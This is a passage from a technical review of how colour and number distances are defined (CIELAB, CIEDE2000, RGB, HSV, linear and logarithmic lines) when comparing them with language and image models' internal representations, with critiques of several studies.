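L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a* axis runs from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. The CIELAB distance is the straight-line distance √(ΔL*² + Δa*² + Δb*²).

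For pure red, R is 1 and G and B are 0. Dividing its X, Y and Z by the values for white gives 0.434, 0.213 and 0.0177, and applying f to these gives 0.757, 0.597 and 0.261. Red is therefore at (53.2, 80.1, 67.2). The same steps put pure green at (87.7, −86.2, 83.2) and pure blue at (32.3, 79.2, −107.9). Red and green differ by 34.5 in lightness, 166.3 in a* and 16.0 in b*, so they are 171 apart. Red and blue are 176 apart, and green and blue are 259 apart.

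In sRGB, red, green and blue are all 361 apart. They are also equally spaced in light-linear RGB and on the HSV hue circle, so none of these targets predicts which two are closest. In CIELAB, the hue angle between green and blue is 170°, compared with 96° between red and green and 94° between blue and red. "The hue circle" is therefore a vague target, like "the flat map", unless the researcher names the colour space.

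Even a small RGB distance is a poor predictor of CIELAB distance. Birchfield generated 2,000 random pairs of colours exactly 30 apart in RGB. Their CIELAB distances ranged from 3.0 to 38.1, with a median of 17.3. Much of this variation comes from how bright the colours are. Adding 30 units of blue to pure green moves it by about 3 in CIELAB, while adding 30 units of green to the dark blue (0, 0, 60) moves it by about 24.

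### CIEDE2000 and the newer spaces

CIELAB still did not predict visible differences equally well everywhere. After several intermediate formulas, the CIE adopted CIEDE2000, which Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* as its current standard. It keeps the CIELAB coordinates, with a small adjustment to a*, but splits the difference between two colours into lightness, chroma (the distance from grey) and hue:

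ΔE₀₀ = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R_T (ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)].

The S terms depend on where the two colours are in the colour space. For example, S_C = 1 + 0.045C̄, where C̄ is the average chroma, so the formula gives less weight to a chroma difference between vivid colours than between greyish ones. R_T is a correction that matters mainly for blues.

Oklab, which Björn Ottosson introduced in 2020, has a structure much like CIELAB's. It applies a cube root to estimates of the three cone responses, then combines the results into a lightness axis and two colour axes. CAM16-UCS starts from a fuller model of colour appearance that also accounts for the brightness of the surroundings. It then compresses colourfulness M to ln(1 + 0.0228M)/0.0228, which brings very vivid colours closer together.

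The table compares four of these measures for red, green, blue, black and white.

| Pair | sRGB | CIELAB | CIEDE2000 | Oklab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red–green | 361 | 171 | 87 | 0.52 |
| Red–blue | 361 | 176 | 53 | 0.54 |
| Green–blue | 361 | 259 | 83 | 0.67 |
| Black–red | 255 | 117 | 50 | 0.68 |
| Black–green | 255 | 148 | 88 | 0.92 |
| Black–blue | 255 | 138 | 40 | 0.55 |
| White–red | 361 | 115 | 46 | 0.45 |
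| White–green | 361 | 120 | 33 | 0.32 |
| White–blue | 361 | 150 | 64 | 0.63 |
| Black–white | 442 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Spearman with CIELAB | −0.06 | | 0.18 | −0.12 |

Black and white are the closest pair in CIELAB and the farthest pair by the other three measures. Pure blue has a chroma of 134 in CIELAB, whereas lightness has a range of only 100, so the vivid colours are farther from each other than black is from white. The rank correlations are low because the five colours are so extreme, and the measures should agree better on more ordinary colours. But researchers often pick extreme colours because their names are common words.

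CIEDE2000 also reverses the order of the red–green and red–blue distances. The hue differences are almost the same, 166 and 173, but the formula divides them by S_H, which is 2.0 for red–green and 3.5 for red–blue.

The formula doesn't always give a metric, because its distances can violate the triangle inequality. Red is 31 from the grey at RGB value 128 and green is 42 from the same grey, which adds up to 73, but red is 87 from green. No arrangement of points can reproduce these distances exactly. *Mathematical Foundations in Visualization* (2019) also illustrates the formula's non-metric behaviour.

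### Small differences and viewing conditions

The CIE designed these formulas for small differences, such as those between two batches of the same paint. CIEDE2000 is meant for colours up to about 5 CIELAB units apart, but nearly all the pairs in a typical target matrix are much farther apart. In *Proximity matters*, Brainard writes that researchers have also widely used CIELAB for larger differences, which he considers reasonable given current knowledge but not secure.

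Koenderink and colleagues tested somewhat larger differences. Eight people adjusted the colour of a disk away from each of 35 reference colours until it looked clearly different in kind, which took a change roughly ten times the smallest visible one. The regions of similar colours were close to ellipsoids. CIEDE2000 predicted quite well which regions would be large, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 35 colours. However, its predicted regions were too elongated, and the measured regions around greys had about three times the predicted volume.

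Some observers also required steps up to four times as large as others did, but the ratio between observers was mostly the same for all colours, so these differences have little effect on RSA.

CIELAB also divides by a white point because the eye adapts to the prevailing light, so the same patch has different coordinates under daylight and lamplight. The conversion above uses D65, the bluish daylight white that sRGB assumes. Other software uses the warmer D50, which gives 164, 184 and 250 for the three distances between pure red, green and blue. Mixing coordinates from programs with different white points could therefore introduce differences that have nothing to do with colour.

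The space between two colour samples affects how different they look. *Perceptual Color Difference Modeling Using Machine Learning and Human Similarity Judgments* (Kadyrgali, Muratbekova and colleagues, 2026) reviews a dozen studies of this effect. In one, people saw differences as 8% larger when only a hairline separated the samples than when they were three inches apart. The reviewed results also make it hard to name a best formula. CAM16-UCS did better than CIEDE2000 in a study of 460 pairs, but in another, of 1,120 pairs, CIEDE2000 did best when there was a gap between the colours.

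Kadyrgali and colleagues also asked seven people to rate the similarity of 2,000 colour pairs. The pairs were up to 222 apart in RGB, so many of the differences were large. Differences in the RGB channels explained 48% of the variation in ratings, while features based on graded colour categories explained 60%. Combining RGB, a hue-based space and the categories explained 70%. So people's ratings of large differences may depend partly on which colour categories the two colours belong to, which a distance between coordinates doesn't capture.

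### Large differences do not add up

One way to calculate a large distance is to add up small steps along a path, as in the path lengths of Modell and colleagues. Hermann von Helmholtz proposed this for colour in the nineteenth century. His proposal lets the size of a small step vary from place to place, and defines the distance between two colours as the length of the shortest path between them. A space with distances defined this way is called Riemannian, and the surface of a globe is an example.

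*Mathematical Foundations in Visualization* describes "hue superimportance", in which a circle of hues at a distance r from grey has a length of about 4πr when measured in perceived differences, twice the 2πr of a flat circle. Riemannian distances can account for this, but no flat space can. CIELAB is flat, so it can't match small perceived differences everywhere. According to *Review of Measures Used for Evaluating Color Difference Models* (2026), nobody knows of any coordinates in which straight-line distance equals perceived difference.

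But path lengths have to add up. If B lies on the shortest path from A to C, a Riemannian space requires

d(A, C) = d(A, B) + d(B, C).

In 2022, Roxana Bujack and colleagues tested this with shades of grey. As Brainard explains, people saw a reference shade and two others, and chose which of the two was closer to it. The researchers fitted one model in which distances along the grey line add up, and another that passed those distances through a curve before predicting the choices. The second model predicted the choices considerably better, with a curve that flattened as distances grew. People therefore see a large difference as smaller than the sum of the small differences between the same two shades, an effect called diminishing returns.

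Suppose one of the two shades is 10 from the reference and the other 15. If perceived distances add up and judgements are equally noisy at all distances, people should find this choice as easy as one between shades at 60 and 65. If large distances are compressed, the second choice is harder.

The result would rule out every Riemannian space, including CIELAB, however its step sizes vary. It doesn't rule out a metric, because diminishing returns make the direct distance shorter than the detour, which the detour rule allows. The square root of the distance along a line is an example of such a metric.

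Brainard finds the test compelling but raises two caveats. The researchers assumed that the shortest path between two greys runs through other greys. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They also pooled many people's answers, and he leaves open whether the pooled data could violate additivity even if each person's judgements obeyed it.

In *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (2025), Stark, Turton and Bujack extended the test to colours. They asked 755 people online to judge colours along two straight lines in CIELAB, one from green to pink and one from blue to orange. Accuracy fell as the differences grew, and on both lines the best model included a flattening curve. They assumed that these lines were shortest paths, and to make this likely they chose lines that are straight or nearly straight according to CIELAB, CIEDE2000 and experiments on constant hue.

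Another possible explanation is that people judge large differences less consistently. Stark and colleagues' models assume the same amount of noise in every judgement, so extra noise at large distances would look like compression. Asking people to rate the size of each difference directly would help separate the two explanations.

How much diminishing returns matter for RSA depends on whether they are the same throughout the colour space. In a statement from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bujack suggested that a damping function that shortens long distances in an otherwise normal space might be enough. If that function depended only on distance, it would not affect rank correlation. But Stark and colleagues found that the curve learned on one line predicted answers on the other less well than that line's own curve did. If the curve varies with location, it can also change which of two pairs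 of colours is farther apart.

Path lengths are still a reasonable approximation for nearby colours. In *Riemannian Inhomogeneity and Anisotropy of Perceptual Color Space*, Molchanov (2025) studies the Riemannian model locally and accepts that it may fail globally. Koenderink and colleagues still propose adding up their measured steps to estimate larger differences, at least "to some extent". In *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space*, Bujack, Stark and colleagues (2025) instead use a non-Riemannian metric to define hue, saturation and lightness.

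No general formula yet replaces CIELAB for large colour differences. For a few dozen colours, a researcher can instead ask people to judge the pairs directly. Compressed distances in a language model are not by themselves a sign of human-like colour vision, since Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts a similar levelling off from co-occurrence alone.

### From a colour word to coordinates

An image model can take a patch of known colour as input, but a text-only model receives a word such as "brown", which has no coordinates. The researcher has to assign them, and can do so in several ways.

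One way to assign coordinates to a colour word such as "brown" is to show people many Munsell chips, ask them to name each one, and average the CIELAB coordinates of the chips they call brown. The World Color Survey, which covered 110 mostly unwritten languages, used 330 chips. Averaging HSV hues directly can give the wrong colour, because 350° and 10° are both reds but their average, 180°, is cyan. Averaging in CIELAB avoids this problem but pulls broad categories towards grey. If people called an 80° arc of equally vivid hues "green", the average would have only 92% of their chroma, and including pale greens would lower it further.

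A second method is to ask people for the best example of each colour word. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay, cited by Kadyrgali and colleagues, found that people from different cultures choose similar best examples, even though the boundaries between their colour categories vary considerably. Best examples of words like "red" and "green" tend to be vivid, so this method usually puts such colours farther apart than averaging does.

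Web surveys cover many more words. The webcomic XKCD, whose colour names Modell and colleagues used, asked its readers to name random colours on their own screens and published one sRGB value for each of the 954 most common names. The standard list of colour names in web browsers is also convenient, but it defines what browsers display rather than how people use the words, and its value for brown differs from XKCD's.

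| Source | Red | Orange | Brown | Brown–red in CIELAB | Brown–orange in CIELAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsers | (255, 0, 0) | (255, 165, 0) | (165, 42, 42) | 50 | 66 |
| XKCD survey | (229, 0, 0) | (249, 115, 6) | (101, 55, 0) | 65 | 57 |

In CIELAB, brown is closer to red than to orange with the browsers' values, but closer to orange with the survey's. A model whose activations placed brown closer to orange would therefore match the CIELAB distances computed from the survey's values and contradict those computed from the browsers'. In RGB, brown is closer to red with either set of values.

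Some colour words also have other meanings. "Orange", "olive" and "salmon" are foods, and a model's activations for them may reflect this, much as the verb "may" disturbed the circle of months. Putting the word in a sentence that makes the colour meaning clear should reduce the problem, but switching to another colour space cannot.

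## Which colour space do models' representations follow?

Most studies of colour in language models compare activations only with CIELAB distances. They find a weak match, which could come from how people perceive colours or just from how colour words group them. Image models take RGB values as input, so RGB is the obvious alternative for them, but most studies of their activations also omit it.

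### Colour words in BERT

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether models trained only on text arrange colour words the way people perceive the colours. They used a survey with 51 one-word names for each of 330 Munsell chips, and kept the 18 most common words, from "red" and "green" to "maroon" and "aqua". Each word's position in CIELAB was the average position of its chips.

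The researchers took activations from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA (a similar model from 2020). They put each colour word into random sentences from the web, or into simple ones such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the vectors. They computed Kendall's correlation with the CIELAB distances. They also trained a linear regression to predict CIELAB coordinates, and scored it by the share of variance it explained minus the share it explained after they shuffled the coordinates.

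| Source of the vectors | Kendall, best layer | Kendall, average layer | Regression, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, random sentences | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| BERT, simple sentences | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, random sentences | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ELECTRA, simple sentences | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| fastText (one fixed vector per word) | 0.23 | | 0.72 |
| Co-occurrence within three words | 0.17 | | 0.71 |

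A Kendall correlation of 0.26 (about 63% of comparisons in the same order) is a weak match, though statistically significant with only 18 words. BERT's best layer matches slightly better than fastText, but its average layer matches worse, and choosing the best of more than 20 layers favours BERT. Size did help, since the best correlation in each of four smaller versions of BERT was between 0.08 and 0.16.

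The regression scores are weaker evidence, although they look far more impressive. Each chip's vector was the average of the vectors for the words people had used to name it, so a green chip left out of training had many green neighbours in the training data with almost the same vector. The regression could have learned one position for each word, even if the 18 word vectors had been random. Shuffling the coordinates does not rule out this shortcut, because shuffling destroys it too. The shortcut would explain why the scores in the last column are so similar, and why even the smallest BERT reached 0.73.

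The colour distances came from CMC, an older formula that, like CIEDE2000, starts from CIELAB coordinates. Abdou and colleagues converted each distance d to a similarity, exp(−0.001d²), to reflect the idea that beyond some distance colours just look different. The conversion can't have affected the Kendall scores, which use only the order of the distances.

Warm colours such as yellow, orange and red fitted CIELAB better than cool ones, and the regression did worst on chips that people mostly called green or blue. The researchers suggest this is connected to evidence that people communicate warm colours more efficiently. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", also fitted less well, while those that often modify a noun fitted better.

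Violet, purple and orange were among the best-fitting words. In both CIELAB and BERT, violet is close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive, black and grey. But Abdou and colleagues found no consistent match in the order of the colours within such clusters. The models seem to capture which colours belong together better than the finer distances between them.

### Colours that occur together in text and in images

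A regression from activations to CIELAB easily overfits with about 20 colour words, and it distorts the distances between the activations. Multidimensional scaling avoids this because it arranges the words using only those distances. For RoBERTa's activations on 20 words from the same survey, it produces a three-dimensional layout that looks roughly like CIELAB after rotation and rescaling.

Images alone give a similar layout when it is calculated from how often two colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs. The calculation treats each colour as a separate symbol, so RGB values cannot affect the result. The similarity suggests that text and images contain some of the same information about which colours are close.

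This comparison is weak evidence for CIELAB in particular, because it was made by eye, with no score and no RGB layout for comparison. Neighbouring pixels also often belong to the same surface and differ only slightly in colour, so their co-occurrence should fit any colour space in which small changes in light are small distances.

### Colour descriptions through the layers of newer models

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) examined every layer of six newer models. Five take only text: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The sixth, PaliGemma 2, also takes images.

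The first dataset had 8,521 plain colour descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages, with more than half in English. The second had 21,364 more figurative names, such as "garden's darkest night", in six languages, from a website where users name colours. The third had 122 Munsell chips. Every item had CIELAB coordinates.

For each item, they averaged the vectors of all its tokens. They turned the cosine distances between these vectors, and the CIELAB distances between the colours, into similarities with exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the median distance. They compared the two sets of similarities using CKA. The table shows scores for the plain English descriptions. The last two columns separate descriptions that contain one of the eleven basic colour terms, such as "red" or "brown", from those that don't, such as "dull teal".

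| Model | Best layer (its number) | Final layer | Best layer, basic term | Best layer, no basic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 (1) | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 (1) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 (0) | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.22 (0) | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 (0) | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

(For Gemma 2 2B, the last two columns use only 27 descriptions each. The others use 2,916 and 1,761.)

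Loyola and colleagues describe activations that match perception in the early to middle layers, then match it less well in later ones. Across models and sets of descriptions, the match peaked between layers 0 and 6. But layer 0 is the embedding layer, where each token has a fixed vector and attention has not yet combined information across tokens. In three of the five models in the table, the representation that best matched CIELAB was therefore just an average of word vectors.

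Shared words may explain the scores. At layer 0, the vector for "dark green" is the average of the vectors for "dark" and "green" (if each is one token), so it is similar to the vector for "light green", which also contains "green". The two colours are also fairly close in CIELAB because both are greens. Descriptions with basic terms reuse the same few words, which could explain why their scores are about four times as high. Loyola and colleagues instead propose that basic terms preserve perceptual structure because they name standard regions of colour space. Scoring a table that records only which descriptions have words in common would help test the shared-word explanation.

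They attribute the later decline to the model's training, since predicting the next token doesn't require distances that match perception. They also found a worse match in layers where a few dimensions accounted for most of the variance. In such layers, colour may have little influence on the distances even if the model still stores it. For example, linear probes could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy at layer 6 of Mistral. Probe accuracy also fell towards the final layers, so some colour information probably becomes harder to recover.

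### Do the Munsell scores favour another colour space?

The Munsell chips scored higher than the descriptions, and their scores persisted into deeper layers. Both sets were scored against CIELAB distances, so this result is not evidence for Munsell's colour system over CIELAB. Testing Munsell's system would require computing distances from steps in Munsell hue, value and chroma, and scoring them on the same items.

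Part of the difference comes from the number of items, because CKA tends to be higher for small sets. When Loyola and colleagues cut the English descriptions to 122, Llama's best score rose from 0.21 to 0.24 and its final score from 0.07 to 0.14. This removed much of the chips' advantage, although scores for the descriptions still fell more in later layers. The remaining difference must come from the stimuli, since nothing else about the target changed.

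The same bias matters when the researchers compare languages. For colours described in two languages, CKA between the two sets of activations was 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the final layer. These scores are much higher than those for CIELAB, and the researchers conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language, not of colour perception. But the scores for languages and for CIELAB are not directly comparable, because a set of matched colours can't be larger than the data for the smaller language, and Portuguese has only 164 plain descriptions.

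### What image models receive

A digital image normally stores each pixel as three sRGB values, and image models take these values as input after a little rescaling. Researchers who define their stimuli in CIELAB have to convert them to sRGB first. A vision transformer, now a common type of image model, cuts the image into patches and applies a linear map to the pixel values in each. For patches of a single colour, a linear map with random weights would produce outputs whose distances are nearly proportional to RGB distances.

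We should therefore expect RGB distances to fit the earliest layers well, unless training has stretched some directions of colour much more than others. Later layers could depart from RGB in ways that depend on the training task. A model trained to reconstruct missing pixels has to predict their exact values, but one trained to name objects can ignore the difference between a red car and a blue one.

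Any claim that an image model has human-like colour perception should be tested against RGB distance as a baseline. sRGB values are already partly perceptual, so a network that only preserved the distances between its inputs would match human judgements to some extent.

### Human colour categories in image models

In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) tested eleven vision transformers on the 330 Munsell chips, shown as flat patches and as shaded spheres. They derived the predicted distances from COLIBRI, a model of colour categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. COLIBRI gives each colour a degree of membership in each of 86 overlapping categories, so a dark reddish colour can belong partly to "dark red" and partly to "black". The predicted distance between two chips is the cosine distance between their lists of memberships.

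Categories and perceptual distances overlap, since colours in the same category tend to look similar. Igali and Shamoi therefore computed a partial correlation, which estimates how closely activations match the categories after removing what both share with CIEDE2000:

(r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)),

where r₁ is the Spearman correlation between activations and categories, r₂ between activations and CIEDE2000, and r₃ between categories and CIEDE2000. The table shows five of the models, tested on shaded spheres.

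| Model | Training task | Correlation with categories | After controlling for CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, large | Reconstruct hidden parts of an image | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2, base | Match views of the same image | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| ViT, base | Name the object | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| CLIP, base | Match images with captions | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| OpenCLIP, large | Match images with captions | 0.44 | −0.03 |

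Controlling for CIEDE2000 removes less than a third of MAE's correlation, more than half of the next three models' correlations, and all of OpenCLIP's. Igali and Shamoi interpret MAE's lead as a closer match to the graded way people organise colours. They suggest that reconstructing pixels preserves low-level detail such as colour.

But the same fact points to RGB. COLIBRI computes its categories from hue, saturation and intensity, which it derives from RGB values, and the study did not control for RGB distance. Suppose a network's distances were exactly RGB distances. If these correlated at 0.7 with both the categories and CIEDE2000, and those two correlated at 0.6 with each other, the network's partial correlation with the categories, controlling for CIEDE2000, would be 0.49. The network would score as high as MAE without having learned any categories. These correlations are invented, but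 they show that controlling for CIEDE2000 does not isolate the effect of categories.

The results by layer make this more plausible. Models trained with captions matched the categories well at the input and less well in later layers. Only the two MAE models kept their match towards the output. At the input, a model has hardly processed the pixels, so a good match there probably comes from RGB.

The category target also gives many pairs of chips the same distance. Any two chips that share no category are exactly 1 apart, whether they are green and blue or green and red. The target can therefore predict which chips are close together, but not how far apart distant ones are.

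### Small differences and brain activity

Ehab and colleagues tested much smaller colour differences in about 50 image models. Around each of 18 reference colours, at several levels of chroma, they used CIEDE2000 to mark the region of colours that people should be unable to tell from the reference. They sampled 250 colours inside the region and 250 outside it. For each model, they took the 250 colours with activations closest to the reference's and compared them with the 250 inside the region, dividing the number of colours in both sets by the number in either.

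The best model scored 0.22, and the researchers conclude that human-like thresholds do not emerge from current training. But choosing 250 of the 500 colours at random should put about 125 inside the region, for a score of 125/375, or 0.33. Straight-line distance in CIELAB would score about 0.86 if the region were an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. A network whose distances increase at all with colour difference should do at least as well as chance. The scoring may have differed from the published description, so these figures are poor evidence for or against human-like thresholds.

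*Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia* (Xu, 2025) compared 31 image models with brain scans of 20 people who saw nine colours. The average correlation between the models' distances and those in the scans was close to zero, at 0.020 when people only looked at the colours and −0.010 when they also judged how similar the colours were. This result can't show which colour space the models follow, because brain scans are noisy and nine colours give only 36 distances.

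Xu also reports that the best models learn the symmetry of the HSV hue circle and that the brain data lack this symmetry. The evidence is a visible stripe along the anti-diagonal of the models' distance matrices. If the nine colours are in hue order, however, a circle should produce stripes parallel to the main diagonal, because the distance depends only on how many steps apart two colours are. Xu leaves a test with actual hue angles to future work.

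Human similarity judgements allow a more direct comparison than brain scans. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) compared convolutional networks and vision transformers with judgements from an online survey, and reports that the networks diverged from people. Ehab and colleagues cite a later comparison of 16 networks with human judgements of 93 colours, in which only CLIP models matched people in fine detail.

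### Direct comparisons between colour spaces

The closest thing to a direct comparison of colour spaces in language models is *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023), which uses the models' answers rather than their activations. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the difference between every pair of 93 colours, given as hex codes, which are sRGB values in another notation. They compared the models' ratings, RGB distance and CIEDE2000 with ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision.

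For their second measure, they tried to match the 93 colours in one table with those in the other using only the distances, not the labels. The matching rate is the share of colours paired with themselves.

| Compared with human ratings | Spearman correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Chance | 0 | 1.1% |

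GPT-4 received RGB values, but its ratings were closer to people's than either RGB or CIEDE2000 distances were, so it probably wasn't just applying the CIEDE2000 formula. The matching rates exaggerate the difference. If the best match shifted every colour one place round a nearly symmetrical hue circle, the rate would be zero even though the two tables were almost the same. Kawakita and colleagues note that the ratings don't show how GPT-4 represents colours internally. As with the models that gave accurate star coordinates, the answers may contain information that the distances between activations don't show.

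A prompt can also supply the colour space. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model saw 60 RGB codes with their colour names, then had to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. When the researchers systematically reassigned the codes but kept the relations between them, the figure was 36%. The model must have used the relations between codes in the prompt, not just remembered pairings of codes and names. RGB is therefore a serious candidate for the space models follow when a prompt contains colour codes, regardless of how their activations for colour words are arranged.

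The best test of HSV comes from vision-language models. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed images of coloured shapes to Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, and averaged the activations for each of 100 evenly spaced HSV hues. The hues formed a closed ring in all three models, but the greens were bunched together. Similarity fell as the angle between hues increased to 90°, then reached a minimum and rose again in places, which simple hue distance doesn't predict.

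These distances also helped to predict the models' behaviour. When a model had to choose which of several colours was most similar to a target, its confidence correlated at 0.60 to 0.66 with a measure based on HSV distance, and at 0.78 to 0.84 with the same measure based on distances between activations. In a separate test, replacing the direction for one colour with the direction for another made the models report the new colour in 85% to 96% of photographs.

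Savietto and colleagues attribute the bunched greens to language, since a wide range of hues is called "green". But CIELAB also predicts bunching. At full saturation and value, the 60° of HSV hue from yellowish green to bluish green span a distance of only 40 in CIELAB, while the 60° from cyan to blue span 169. The two explanations make different predictions for blue (240°) and violet (270°), which are only 17 apart in CIELAB but have different names.

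The next table lists which studies scored a rival space on the same items, and how much the result changed.

| Study | Main target | Rival on the same items | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues | CIELAB, with the CMC formula | None | |
| Loyola and colleagues | CIELAB | None | |
| Igali and Shamoi | Colour categories | CIEDE2000, as a control | MAE from 0.67 to 0.47, OpenCLIP from 0.44 to −0.03 |
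| Ehab and colleagues | CIEDE2000 regions | None | |
| Xu | Brain activity | None (HSV by eye) | |
| Savietto and colleagues | HSV, to predict confidence | The model's own distances | From 0.60–0.66 to 0.78–0.84 |
| Kawakita and colleagues | RGB, to predict human ratings | CIEDE2000 | From 0.60 to 0.71 |

None of them scores CIELAB against RGB or HSV on a language model's activations.

### Perceptual geometry, a hue circle or categories?

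A network that represented only colour categories could match CIELAB quite well. Suppose the items are red, green and blue, each in a bright version (255) and a dark one (128), and a network gives both versions of each colour the same vector, with the three vectors equally far apart. The Spearman correlation between its distances and CIELAB's is 0.69, even though its vectors don't encode brightness or which hues are more similar. A correlation with CIELAB is therefore weak evidence of perceptual geometry if many of the items share a category.

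But categories alone can't explain the results for BERT. All 18 items in that study were different colour words, so a network that treated every word as a separate category would place them all equally far apart. The correlation has to come from relations between the words, such as violet being closer to purple than to olive. This is some coarse evidence of perceptual structure, but RGB or a hue-based space might fit the results just as well.

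The evidence for a hue circle is weaker than it looks in the plots. If all the stimuli are vivid colours that differ only in hue, they already form a loop, and any network that gives similar vectors to similar colours will produce one too. This applies to the ring that Savietto and colleagues found and, to a large extent, to the loop that Modell and colleagues found after removing pale and greyish colours. A hue circle also ignores saturation and brightness, so it could be at most part of the geometry.

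In language models, the category explanation seems to account for the most evidence so far. It fits BERT's clusters, which have no consistent inner order, and the much higher scores for descriptions with basic colour terms. But shared words could produce those higher scores without any colour knowledge, so the newer models' scores are weaker support for the explanation than they appear.

Colour categories in image models need not come from language. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports such categories in a network trained to recognise objects, and notes that infants and various animals also seem to group colours without words. Savietto and colleagues leave open whether the bunching in their models comes from the language component. But nobody has ruled out RGB distance as an explanation in these models, so some apparently human categories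 may be groups of similar pixel values.

GPT-4's ratings are the strongest evidence for perceptual geometry, because they matched human ratings better than either colour space did. But people's ratings seem to depend partly on colour categories, as Kadyrgali and colleagues found, so GPT-4's ratings may also reflect those categories.

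## How far apart are two numbers on a linear and on a logarithmic line?

A number already has a value, so 99 doesn't need to be assigned coordinates as "brown" does. We only have to choose how to turn two values into a distance, and studies of language models disagree on how to do this. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, lists earlier work that found logarithmic spacing, linear encoding, a separate circle for each digit, and a mixture of numerical distance and similarity between the written digits.

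The linear distance |a − b| and the logarithmic distance |log a − log b| belong to one family, the power law |a^β − b^β|. With β = 1 it is the linear line, and with β = ½ it is the square-root line. At β = 0 all distances would be zero, but for very small β, a^β is approximately 1 + β log a, so

|a^β − b^β| ≈ β |log a − log b|.

RSA ignores the overall factor β, so the logarithmic line is the limit of the family as β approaches 0.

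Other candidate distances depend on how we write the number. Edit distance is the smallest number of digits we must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Digit circles space the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle of radius 1, with one circle each for hundreds, tens and units (with leading zeros). We then take the straight-line distance across all three circles. A remainder circle places each number by its remainder after division, here by 10.

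| Pair | Linear | Square root | Logarithmic | Edit distance | Digit circles | Remainder circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 9 and 10 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 99 and 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3 | 1.07 | 0.62 |
| 100 and 200 | 100 | 4.14 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 100 and 900 | 800 | 20.00 | 2.20 | 1 | 1.18 | 0 |

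Distances based on magnitude and on written form differ most for 99 and 100. They are the closest pair on the logarithmic line and tie for closest on the linear line, but they share no digits, so they are the farthest pair by edit distance. In contrast, 100 and 900 are far apart on both lines but differ in only one digit.

A network could also combine several of these. For example, the helix described earlier adds remainder circles to a line for magnitude, so its target matrix would be a weighted sum of squared distances, like the one Berdnikov and Liokumovich fitted to the night sky.

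### The range of numbers decides whether the question has an answer

How well a study can distinguish the linear line from the logarithmic one depends on which numbers it uses. The table shows the correlation between the two target matrices for three sets of numbers.

| Numbers | Pairs | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every whole number from 1 to 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 | 45 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
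| Every whole number from 101 to 120 | 190 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

From 101 to 120, the linear and logarithmic lines are hard to tell apart. The logarithmic step from 101 to 102 is 0.0099 and the step from 119 to 120 is 0.0084, so the logarithmic line is nearly a linear line on a smaller scale. Whenever one pair of numbers is farther apart than another on the linear line, it is also farther apart on the logarithmic line. Spearman's correlation between the two sets of distances is below 1 only because the linear distances include ties, such as the 19 pairs that are exactly 1 apart.

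The linear and logarithmic lines differ most for small numbers. Sampling evenly from 1 to 1,000 helps tell them apart less than you might expect from the wide range, because 90% of the numbers are above 100. Spacing the numbers by ratio gives small numbers a larger share of the pairs.

The set of numbers can change which line fits better. For 1, 2, 10 and 20, the square-root line is closer to the logarithmic line, with a rank correlation of 0.97. For the ten numbers in the second row, it is closer to the linear line, with a correlation of 0.97 compared with 0.74 for the logarithmic line. If two researchers used these different sets to test only the linear and logarithmic lines on a network with square-root spacing, they could reach opposite conclusions, each with a correlation of 0.97.

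### How quickly people compare digits

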